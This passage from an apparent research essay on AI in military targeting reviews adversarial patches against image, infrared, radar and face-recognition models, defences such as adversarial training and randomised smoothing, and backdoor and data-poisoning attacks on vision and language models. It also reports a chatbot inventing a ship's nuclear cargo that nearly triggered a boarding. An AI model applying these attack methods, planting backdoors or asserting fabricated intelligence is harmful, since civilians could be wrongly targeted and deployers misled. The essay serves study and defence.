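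The elections took place on 3 November. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru reported in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) that the reasons for the strike were still not public.

A UN fact-finding mission was more definite. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That conclusion does not concern Iranian deception. Trump has suggested that Iran hit the school itself, not that it tricked the Americans into hitting it.

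Palantir has since changed its software so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A check that compares old records with recent imagery might have saved the children in Minab. But an adversary could deceive such a check, as it could the warning software that CNA proposes.

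### A ship, a car and sunlight on clouds

In the spring of 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the fullest account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its official list of cargo. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

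Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake and called off the operation, according to Hindustan Times and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false". CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and the military has not confirmed the story. It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one.

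The report's format may have made the error harder to spot. Readers normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources in a standard intelligence report, and this one looked like any other even though a chatbot had supplied its central claim. The ship's crew would have faced an armed boarding party because of the error.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the case to illustrate the risk of mixing intelligence with commercial and public sources, and argues that an adversary who poisons data to fool a targeting system may end up harming civilians. The warning is reasonable, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that someone planted false data about this ship, and a chatbot can invent a cargo without being fed false data. The essay also says that the supposed components were bound for Iran, but according to AFP's summary, CNN's story did not give a destination.

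The 2021 drone strike in Kabul shows that the same kind of mistake can happen without a chatbot. Analysts thought the containers they saw might hold explosives, but they held water. If an enemy had planted the original clue, the drone video would have looked the same. The Pentagon admitted the mistake in less than a month, so outsiders could examine the chain of errors while memories were fresh.

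Natural events can also produce false signals as convincing as planted ones. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for the launch of five American nuclear missiles, according to Arab News. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not know what was wrong with the sensor, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles and refused to report the alert as confirmed.

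### Why an attack may look like an accident

An adversarial attack usually produces the same visible result as an ordinary error. If software labels a bus as a missile launcher, the officers see the wrong label with a confidence score beside it. The cause could be bad light, poor training data, or a panel designed to cause the error. A well-designed panel might pass for an advertisement.

The strike can destroy the evidence. A missile that hits the bus also burns the panel, and the adversary may reach the site before investigators do. US investigators would have needed access to a country the US was at war with to examine the site in Minab.

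Motive is also weak evidence of an adversarial attack. A government can exploit a massacre that it did nothing to cause, so Iran's extensive use of the Minab deaths, including the "#168" pins its national football team wore on arriving at the World Cup, does not show that it caused them. Either side may also have an interest in promoting the wrong explanation. A deployer may prefer to blame enemy deception for deaths caused by its own carelessness, and an adversary whose deception killed civilians will want the deployer to take the blame.

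Because ordinary errors are so common, a suspicious clue proves less than it seems to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deception causes 1 in 100 false target nominations. Investigators find a strange printed panel beside the object, which they would expect in 80 per cent of deceptions but only 5 per cent of ordinary errors. Out of 10,000 false nominations:

- Deceptions with a panel: 100 × 0.80 = 80
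- Ordinary errors with a panel: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

The chance that this one was a deception is 80 / 575, or about 14 per cent. The investigators then cover the panel in the saved image and run the model again, and the false label disappears. If covering the panel would remove the false label in 90 per cent of the deceptions and 10 per cent of the ordinary errors, 72 deceptions and about 50 errors remain, and the chance of deception rises to 59 per cent. The investigators would still need evidence of intent, such as an intercepted order or a store of identical panels.

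They can run that test only if the deployer has kept the original image and the exact version of the model. The records needed differ with the kind of deception:

| Suspected deception | Records to keep | What would point to an attack | What might still be innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised object | Original image, model version, label and confidence score | The error depends on one added panel, and similar panels appear near other false detections | An ordinary sign happens to confuse the model |
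| Corrupted model | Training data, a history of changes, and a digital fingerprint of the approved model | The model in use differs from the approved one, or fails only when one unusual feature appears | A contractor labelled images carelessly |
| False database entry | Every edit, with its author, time and source | Someone used a stolen account, or several "separate" reports came from one person | A clerk copied an old entry |
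| False position | Raw navigation signals and readings from the motion sensors | The satellite position jumps while the motion sensors show steady flight | The receiver is faulty, or friendly forces are interfering with it |
| Misled chatbot | The user's question, the documents it drew on and its full answer | A document contains a hidden instruction or a forged fact that reappears in the answer | The chatbot invented the claim |

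Records like these make error a better explanation for Minab than an adversarial attack. The military classification had once been correct, and the analyst's observations are still in another system. An entry from an unknown source a week before the war would have been much more suspicious. For the Chinese ship, the chat log and underlying documents should show whether the chatbot misread an accurate manifest, repeated a false one or made up the cargo.

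Investigators would also need to know who had access to the data to tell whether a false entry came from a spy or from a soldier's mistake. In 2025, the Army could not establish who had access to the data in its new battlefield communications system.

The US military may not keep even the most basic of these records. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon was pressed about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Hehir campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons and doesn't quote the reply in full. If her account is accurate, investigators can't establish whether someone deceived an AI system in those strikes, because they don't know whether one was used.

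The companies that supply the models may be unable to provide the missing information. According to Amnesty International USA, the chief executive of Anthropic said in an interview that he did not know whether or how US forces had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Once a model runs on a classified network, the deployer may hold the only logs and can decide whether anyone else sees them.

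## How can objects and patterns fool image recognition, and what defends against it?

The evidence that people can deceive image-recognition models comes mostly from experiments. Researchers have hidden cars from overhead cameras and pedestrians from infrared cameras, and they have made face-recognition software mistake one person for another. They usually worked at short range, often against models they could study in advance. Nearly all used a computer to search for a change in the camera's image that would make a wrong answer more likely.

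### Searching for a wrong answer

To deceive a finished model, an adversary adjusts the picture instead of the parameters. Let x be a photo of a bus, x′ an altered version of it, and yₜ the wrong label the adversary wants, such as "launcher". The adversary looks for the x′ that solves

maximise log P( yₜ | x′ )  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

P(yₜ | x′) is the probability the model gives to "launcher" for the altered photo. The expression ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much the photo has changed, and the limit ε keeps that change small enough that a person still sees a bus. The logarithm makes the calculation easier without affecting which altered photo has the highest probability. For each pixel, the computer works out whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "launcher", changes all the pixels accordingly, and repeats.

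This is a targeted attack, because the adversary wants one particular wrong label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the adversary only has to lower the probability of the right one, which is usually easier. An untargeted attack is enough to hide a launcher, because it doesn't matter whether the software labels it a lorry, a shed or nothing at all. Making a bus look like a launcher is more directly dangerous to the passengers, but it requires a targeted attack, which is usually harder.

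### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a simple sum how changes too small to notice can reverse a model's answer. Imagine a very basic model that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The adversary changes every pixel by only 0.01, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones. Every change now pushes the score in the same direction:

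10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

A bus that scored −6 now scores 4, and the model labels it a launcher. Random noise of the same size would shift the score by only about 0.1, because most of its effects on the score would cancel out. A model can therefore handle grainy images well and still be fooled by an adversary. The adversary's changes also shift the score further when the image has more pixels.

Image-recognition models are more complicated than this sum, and researchers disagree about how well it explains their failures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on deep networks, the many-layered models used for image recognition. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right, a network should behave almost like a simple sum as a picture changes into its adversarial version. The networks behaved less like a sum during that change than when the picture changed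 in a random direction.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews another explanation, in which adversarial changes contain patterns that help to tell the training categories apart, although people don't use them. Researchers have trained a classifier on adversarial pictures alone. On this view, the model has learned something true about its training pictures that is easy to fake, like the sand under the launchers. Developers would then have to change what models learn, which is harder than fixing an arithmetic fault.

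### From a picture to an object

An adversary can rarely edit the pixels inside the deployer's camera, so it has to change the scene. Early attacks often failed at this step, because a pattern that worked on screen stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem by searching for a pattern that works on average across many views:

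maximise E [ log P( yₜ | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here t is one possible camera view of the object, with a certain angle, distance and lighting, and E is the average over all the views the adversary expects. The term d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ is the weight the adversary gives to keeping that difference small.

The MIT team made its turtle this way, with full access to the model and "rifle" picked at random as the target label. In 100 photos of the printed turtle from various viewpoints, the model called it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. A baseball designed to pass as an espresso fooled the model less often. The model labelled it an espresso in 59 photos and a baseball in ten. It recognised versions of both objects without the patterns every time.

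The attack was easier in these photos than it would be on a battlefield, because each photo showed one object that the model only had to name. A sentry gun would first have to find a small figurine in the hand of someone walking home. Athalye and colleagues also found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions.

An adversarial patch is a bold pattern confined to a small area, such as a poster or the front of a T-shirt. People can see it without knowing what it does. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it works on a model that nobody has tampered with, but the camera needs a clear view of it. According to the caption of the T-shirt photograph in the Lieber Institute article, the wearer goes undetected only while the pattern is fully displayed, so folding an arm across it might be enough to make him detectable again.

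### Fooling a model the adversary has never seen

Armed forces don't publish their models, so attackers may have to rely on transfer, where a pattern made for one model also fools another. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the research institute RAND measured how much secrecy protects a model. They trained a small model on a standard set of everyday pictures and attacked it with different amounts of knowledge about it. The model classified 73 per cent of normal pictures correctly.

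| What the adversary knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

In the RAND team's tests, keeping everything secret raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Also blurring the adversary's training pictures, to imitate a different sensor, added just two more points. However, the attacks changed pixels directly, and the team warned that results would vary from model to model.

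Attacks can also fail to transfer from one model to another. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which patches designed to hide people from one version of a popular detector worked poorly against the next version.

### Cars and aircraft seen from above

Overhead imagery matters most for target nomination, and an experiment with it shows that patches can be strong but are easy to overrate. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) trained a common but ageing detector to find cars from above. They used full knowledge of the detector to design patches against it, then pasted the patches into photos of a side street. A patch on each car's roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms,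 from 56 to 6 out of 100.

A random pattern on the roof also cut the detector's score, to 20. By this measure, most of the drop came from covering the roof with anything at all, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the design of their patch. Their other measure supports them better, since the designed patch lowered the detector's confidence in each car by 73 per cent on average and the random one by 29 per cent. Simulated bad weather lowered the score to 34 without any patch, which fits the reports of Maven's poor results in snow.

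On screen, patches on the ground around the car lowered confidence most. Outdoors, roof patches worked better, probably because they moved with the car and stayed in view. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to Du and colleagues, so the newer paper adds little evidence from real streets.

Du and colleagues printed their patches and filmed real cars from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone 60 metres up. In the examples they show, the detector's confidence fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40, below their 0.5 cut-off for a detection. They knew everything about the detector and designed each patch using photos of the place where they would test it.

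Other researchers have done the same for military-looking targets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patches meant to hide aircraft. Lian, Wang and colleagues report in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) that patterns placed around a target, without covering it, can fool several detectors. A pattern on the ground stays there after the target leaves, so if a family later parked beside it, software counting civilians might miss their car.

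The RAND team's patches were much less effective in conditions closer to a military search. A drone filmed a Jeep driving through scrub and desert, with patches on the car and along its route. The team knew all three detectors it was trying to fool, and its patches had cut detection almost to zero in on-screen tests. In the real footage, they stopped working when the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

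Du and colleagues succeeded from twice that height, perhaps because they had designed their patches for those exact scenes. But surveillance aircraft may watch from many kilometres away, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large to mount on a vehicle.

They add that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would reveal a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That estimate may be too optimistic for whoever deploys the detector. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and its failures would come in bunches. A bend in the road might expose the vehicle for several seconds, and then it could go undetected for a minute.

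The RAND team concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are less of a threat to the US military than academic papers imply, partly because cheaper methods, such as putting a launcher under a barn roof, often work better. To save time and money, the team studied only hiding, so its conclusion doesn't cover false positives, the errors that would put a bus on a target list. Researchers have made patches that push an image classifier towards any label they choose, but the experiments with overhead images described here all tried to make objects disappear. It is still unclear how easily someone could make a detector report a launcher that isn't there in images taken from a realistic height.

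### Infrared and radar

Infrared cameras record heat, so patterns printed in ordinary ink may not affect them. Researchers instead use materials that change how warm a person appears. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested a cold patch against nine pedestrian detectors on five sets of infrared images and reports a 92.59 per cent success rate in physical experiments. The same patch design worked across models and image sets. Such detectors normally watch for pedestrians at fairly close range, so this success rate is weak evidence of how well the patch would work against a drone several kilometres away.

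Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Few people can read these images without training, so it is tempting to leave the job to software. The RAND team simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles and found that a detector's score fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. When the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles, its score recovered to 56. Reflectors appear as bright spots in the image, so they may draw an analyst's attention to the vehicles they are meant to hide.

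Newer radar research has not yet fully moved beyond computer simulation. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes how researchers began by altering digital images and moved on to simulating physical objects. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, criticise earlier radar attacks for ignoring what someone could build. Their attack weakens part of the radar signal, and they report that it works across several models. This is weaker evidence of danger in real use than the printed patches on real cars.

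### Borrowing someone else's face

An untargeted attack on face recognition, called dodging, stops the software from recognising the wearer of an adversarial object or pattern. A targeted attack, called impersonation, makes the software identify the wearer as a chosen person. An attacker would need impersonation to make the software place a particular innocent man at a meeting of fighters.

*Ghost Attack* (October 2026) reports success at both. It adapts Pepper's Ghost, an old theatre trick that makes an image appear by reflection, to mix another person's features into the camera's view of the wearer's face. The attack succeeded at a high rate against five open-source face-recognition models. It also got past software that looks for masks and held-up photographs, and software that looks for pictures blended from two faces. But the equipment has to sit between the face and the camera, so the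 attack would probably suit a checkpoint, where people stand still, better than a camera above a busy street. It also might not work on a military system trained on different data.

Most other methods have similar limits. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that researchers have struggled to make adversarial make-up work outside the laboratory. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) tests both dodging and impersonation with volunteers and near-infrared cameras. It counts an impersonation as successful only if the software's top match is the chosen person. All four models it tested identified every face correctly before the attack, which would be very unlikely with real surveillance footage.

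Dodging can also implicate a stranger. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed face patch made without access to the inner workings of the model it was meant to fool. In most of the tests, the software scored the wearer as more similar to unrelated people, whom he had not chosen, than to himself. Surveillance software that returns the closest matches in its database could then put one of those people at the top of the list. Soldiers looking for a fighter who only wanted to avoid recognition might go to that person's house instead.

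### Training on attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while training it and teach it the correct answers. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the worst error an adversary could cause near each picture:

minimise over θ:  (1/N) Σ  max L( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ),  where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

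In adversarial training, the developer first looks for the small change to a picture that makes the model's error largest, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate on attacked pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise instead left the rate at 86 to 90 per cent. When the adversarially trained model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81 per cent, so an officer couldn't have relied on low scores to spot the remaining mistakes.

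Adversarial training takes a lot of computing because it requires finding a new attack for every picture. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, although the digit model improved slightly. In a targeting system, lower accuracy would mean more mistakes when the system is not under attack. Nobody knows how common attacks are, and if they are rare, the defence could cause more wrong nominations than it prevents.

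The training also prepares a model mainly for the kind of attack its developers anticipated. A model trained on faint changes across the whole image may still fail against a patch on a roof. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training with patches in realistic places, on vehicles and around them.

Many other defences seemed to work until someone tried an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Some defences had only made it harder to calculate which changes would fool the model, and attackers found other ways to calculate them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, list several studies that broke published defences with adaptive attacks, including one that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial pictures. A test that a defence survives shows only that one particular attack failed, as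 they point out, and an adversary in a war would keep trying others.

### A guarantee with a limited radius

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's output. The best-known method for large images is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on each copy, and uses the most common label. Because a small adversarial change is much weaker than the noise, it can change only a few of the labels.

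Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label can't change as long as the adversary's change is smaller than the radius

R = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ the probability of the winning label, p₂ the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ a standard function that converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the model calls 99 per cent of the noisy copies a bus, which leaves at most 1 per cent for any other label:

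R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A radius of 1.0 would let an adversary turn one pixel from black to white, or change each of 1,000 pixels by about 3 per cent of its range.

A patch is far bigger than that. One measuring 50 by 50 pixels would cover about 5 per cent of a typical test picture. If it changed each of its 2,500 pixels by half the brightness range, the total change would be

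√(2,500 × 0.5²) = 25

This is more than 20 times the guaranteed radius, so the patch might still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

Providing the guarantee also lowers accuracy and takes a lot of computation. At a radius of 1.0, the smoothed model labelled 57 per cent of a large standard set of photos correctly, and only 37 per cent both correctly and with the guarantee. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds on a graphics card released in 2018, while labelling one without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

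Even a valid certificate guarantees only that changes to the image within a set limit won't change the label. If the model already mistakes a clean picture of a bus for a launcher, the certificate covers that wrong label. An officer who saw "certified" beside a target might easily think it meant the target had been correctly identified.

Researchers are trying to extend such guarantees. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that protect against changes of other shapes, and results that show the method's limits. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) cites PatchCleanser, a certified defence made for patches. It protects classifiers, which name what is in a picture. Targeting software also has to find objects in a wide scene, which gives an adversary more ways to interfere.

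### Finding and removing patches

A patch often looks odd, so software can search for it and cover it before the model processes the picture. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 method that does this and doesn't require knowing the attack in advance. They also cite a 2025 comparison of such defences, which found that locating the patch accurately doesn't always restore the detector's performance. The detector still has to recognise the car with part of the picture missing.

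An adversary can also make patches that don't look odd. *Thermal Topology Collapse* reports that image-repair defences had difficulty removing its smooth, cold shapes. *Ghost Attack* got past detectors built to catch fake faces.

Defenses that remove too much of an image could endanger civilians. Software that treats any bold printed shape as suspicious might mask the red cross on a hospital roof. A safer design would flag the shape and keep the original picture for a person to examine, but this takes up reviewers' time.

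With video, the software can also check whether objects behave sensibly from one frame to the next and flag, for example, a lorry that disappears in the middle of an empty road. The RAND team suggests a similar check using size. The deployer could run the model on each picture at several sizes, because a patch that works at one scale will rarely work at all of them. Each extra version requires more computation.

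### Checking one sensor against another

In its 2022 report, the RAND team had more confidence in comparing different kinds of sensor, though some attacks can now fool two kinds at once. The team argued that adversarial attacks could fool only one kind at a time, so a printed patch that defeated a camera would not affect a radar. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes an attack that fooled visible-light and infrared detectors simultaneously, and a 2023 study also produced a single patch for several kinds of sensor. A camera and an infrared sensor on the same drone therefore confirm each other's findings less reliably than their different technologies suggest. Radar is still a better check, since none of these patches was designed to fool it.

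The deployer also has to decide what to do when sensors disagree. Take the earlier example of 50 military and 9,950 civilian objects. Suppose that each of two sensors finds 90 per cent of the military objects and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the others, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule for nominating a target | Military objects found | Civilian objects marked |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 45 | about 100 |
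| Either sensor is enough | about 50 | about 198 |
| Both sensors must agree | about 40 | about 1 |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects civilians far better, but it also helps an adversary hide, because fooling either sensor is enough. An army worried about missing launchers might instead accept a detection from either sensor, and would then nominate about 200 times as many civilian objects as targets. Requiring agreement also protects civilians less if one object can fool both sensors.

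Software can combine sensor data badly even without an adversary. The RAND report examines a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. The RAND team recommends that military systems keep tracking an object even when its label changes. It also warns against a simple majority vote among sensors, because two of the three had failed to identify her correctly.

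### Secrecy and repairs

Keeping the model secret is the easiest defence, but the RAND test suggests it gives only modest protection. The team also tried splitting the training data among three models, so that the deployer could switch to another if someone stole the first. Each model had learned from less data, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective, but accuracy without an attack fell by 20 per cent.

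Good computer security would at least stop an adversary from stealing the model or changing pictures inside the network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls it the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that attacks designed by academics may fail in real situations, and that an adversary with access to the computers would often find a cyber attack more practical. But computer security doesn't stop someone from designing an adversarial poster on a substitute model and putting it up in a street.

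Once the deployer knows about a pattern, the repair can be quick. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) reports that Google updated its online vision system after the turtle's makers fooled it in a related project. The RAND team expects a military to need days or weeks to develop a fix and then only hours to install it. The team says the time it takes to notice the attack depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. If the pattern produces false targets, the military might notice the attack only after it has struck a bus.

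## How can a model be corrupted before it is fielded, and can the corruption be found?

A printed patch exploits patterns that a model learned from untampered training data. An adversary can instead poison the data or the model so that the model learns a pattern the adversary chose. The adversary has to do this before the system enters service, perhaps years before, but may later need only a strip of cloth to trigger the planted error.

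### Where a model comes from

A developer who wants to detect launchers usually starts with a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on millions of public pictures and which can already tell wheels from windows. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of military images that contractors have labeled by hand. After the system enters service, the developer may update it with new pictures from the field.

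An outsider may be able to reach any of these stages. Public pictures and text come from websites that an adversary can sometimes edit or buy. Pre-trained models often come from sharing sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers offered a tampered model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted one. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors (or "trojans") that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, as the first experiment with backdoors in image classifiers showed in 2017.

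A developer that builds its own models still depends on its staff and computers. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach private models, which an attacker could have altered. An insider can tamper with a model without breaking in. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sabotaged the training of a model by changing its code.

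Model updates are vulnerable even to people who have no access to the developer's computers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences, that an adversary can alter physical objects in the hope that someone photographs them and trains a model on the pictures. An armed group that controls a valley could do this for months, but it would not control how the pictures were labelled and couldn't be sure that the developer would use them.

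### Planting a backdoor

An adversary who plants a backdoor wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so that nobody suspects it, and to give a chosen output whenever the trigger appears.

In the simplest method, the adversary adds a trigger t to a few of the N training pictures and changes their labels to the one it wants, ŷ. The developer then runs the usual training procedure, which now minimises

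(1/N) [ Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + Σ L( f(xⱼ + t; θ), ŷ ) ]

The first sum covers the clean pictures and the second covers the altered ones, where xⱼ + t is a picture containing the trigger. The two sums barely conflict because the trigger appears only in the second, so the model can keep everything it has learned about launchers and lorries and add a single exception. The exception is easy to learn because the trigger looks much the same in every picture, while launchers vary.

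Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. An effective backdoor scores high on both, but testing with ordinary pictures measures only clean accuracy.

A reviewer looking through the training set might notice a bus labeled "launcher". An adversary can avoid this with a clean-label attack, which leaves every label correct and changes only the pictures, sometimes too slightly for a person to see. Someone with access to the finished model can skip the training data and edit the parameters directly. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on language models in which 15 examples and their poisoned counterparts were enough to make such an edit.

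IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates possible soldiers from civilians by their combat clothing, but which an adversary has trained to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The example closely resembles Kwik's hypothetical sunglasses. IARPA explains that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would disrupt the system's everyday work and make users suspicious. The adversary's soldiers would therefore put on the patch only when they needed it.

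An adversary could also use the same method in reverse, training the classifier to label anyone with a certain patch as a soldier and then getting villagers to wear it. The effect would resemble that of Kwik's turtles, but with less guesswork, because the adversary has already trained the model to respond to the patch.

The reverse case could also harm people the adversary never thought about. Researchers have used ordinary features such as glasses or a red car as triggers by changing only the labels of pictures that already contained them. An object rare in the developer's test pictures may be common where the army sends the system. If the trigger were a work jacket sold mainly in one province, thousands of farmers there might set it off without the adversary doing anything more.

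A trigger can be an arrangement of moving figures rather than an object. TrojAI's test team trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a target among other moving figures while avoiding an obstacle. When the figures took up certain positions relative to the robot, it drove at the obstacle instead. The team wanted to represent a scene in which some bystanders are malicious. On a real street, innocent bystanders might occasionally take up the same positions by chance.

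### How little corrupted data is enough

Researchers had mostly assumed that an adversary could get corrupted data into a training set, and studied what would happen next. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get it there. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, often years after someone compiled the list. By then some website owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy the names and put up different pictures.

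For 60 dollars a year, the team could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent of a collection called LAION-400M. It bought a few expired domains for each of ten collections and recorded more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, but it supplied no pictures. The team then replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60 per cent of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label that the team wanted.

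Three old sets of celebrity faces were the most exposed to this attack, with between 3.7 and 6.5 per cent of their pictures on expired domains. A developer who used one to build face-recognition software might have unknowingly trained it on the wrong person's face.

Carlini and colleagues found a second weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the encyclopaedia that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. A false edit made shortly before a copy is made stays in that copy. The team also checked two of the image collections for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

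*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of corrupted documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The experiments described above measured the share, which suggested that larger models would be safer. If an adversary had to corrupt 0.1 per cent of the text, a figure from earlier research, it would have to write more as training sets grew.

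Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. A share of 0.1 per cent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

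One likely reason is that extra clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor, because the trigger phrase never appears in it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a model to answer harmful requests if a trigger followed the question. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

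The result has several limits. The team planted only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and gibberish would alert an analyst at once. Making a model recommend the wrong building with a plausible explanation might take many more documents. The largest model was small by commercial standards. The team also added the documents directly to the training text, whereas a real adversary would have to get them past the developer's filters.

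Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages. Reese and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that did include such later training. With 0.1 per cent of the original text poisoned, three of four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect afterwards, including one that manipulated the model's beliefs. That kind is closer to what an adversary would want from a decision-support system, but it needed a far larger share of the data than the gibberish backdoor.

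Real cases are much less dramatic than the experiments. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical and presents four cases. The first is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it. The second is the Russian-linked Pravda Network, which places manipulated material on open sites, including Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it. The third is the work on LAION and Wikipedia by Carlini and colleagues, who corrupted nothing outside their own laboratory. The fourth is a research study on models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

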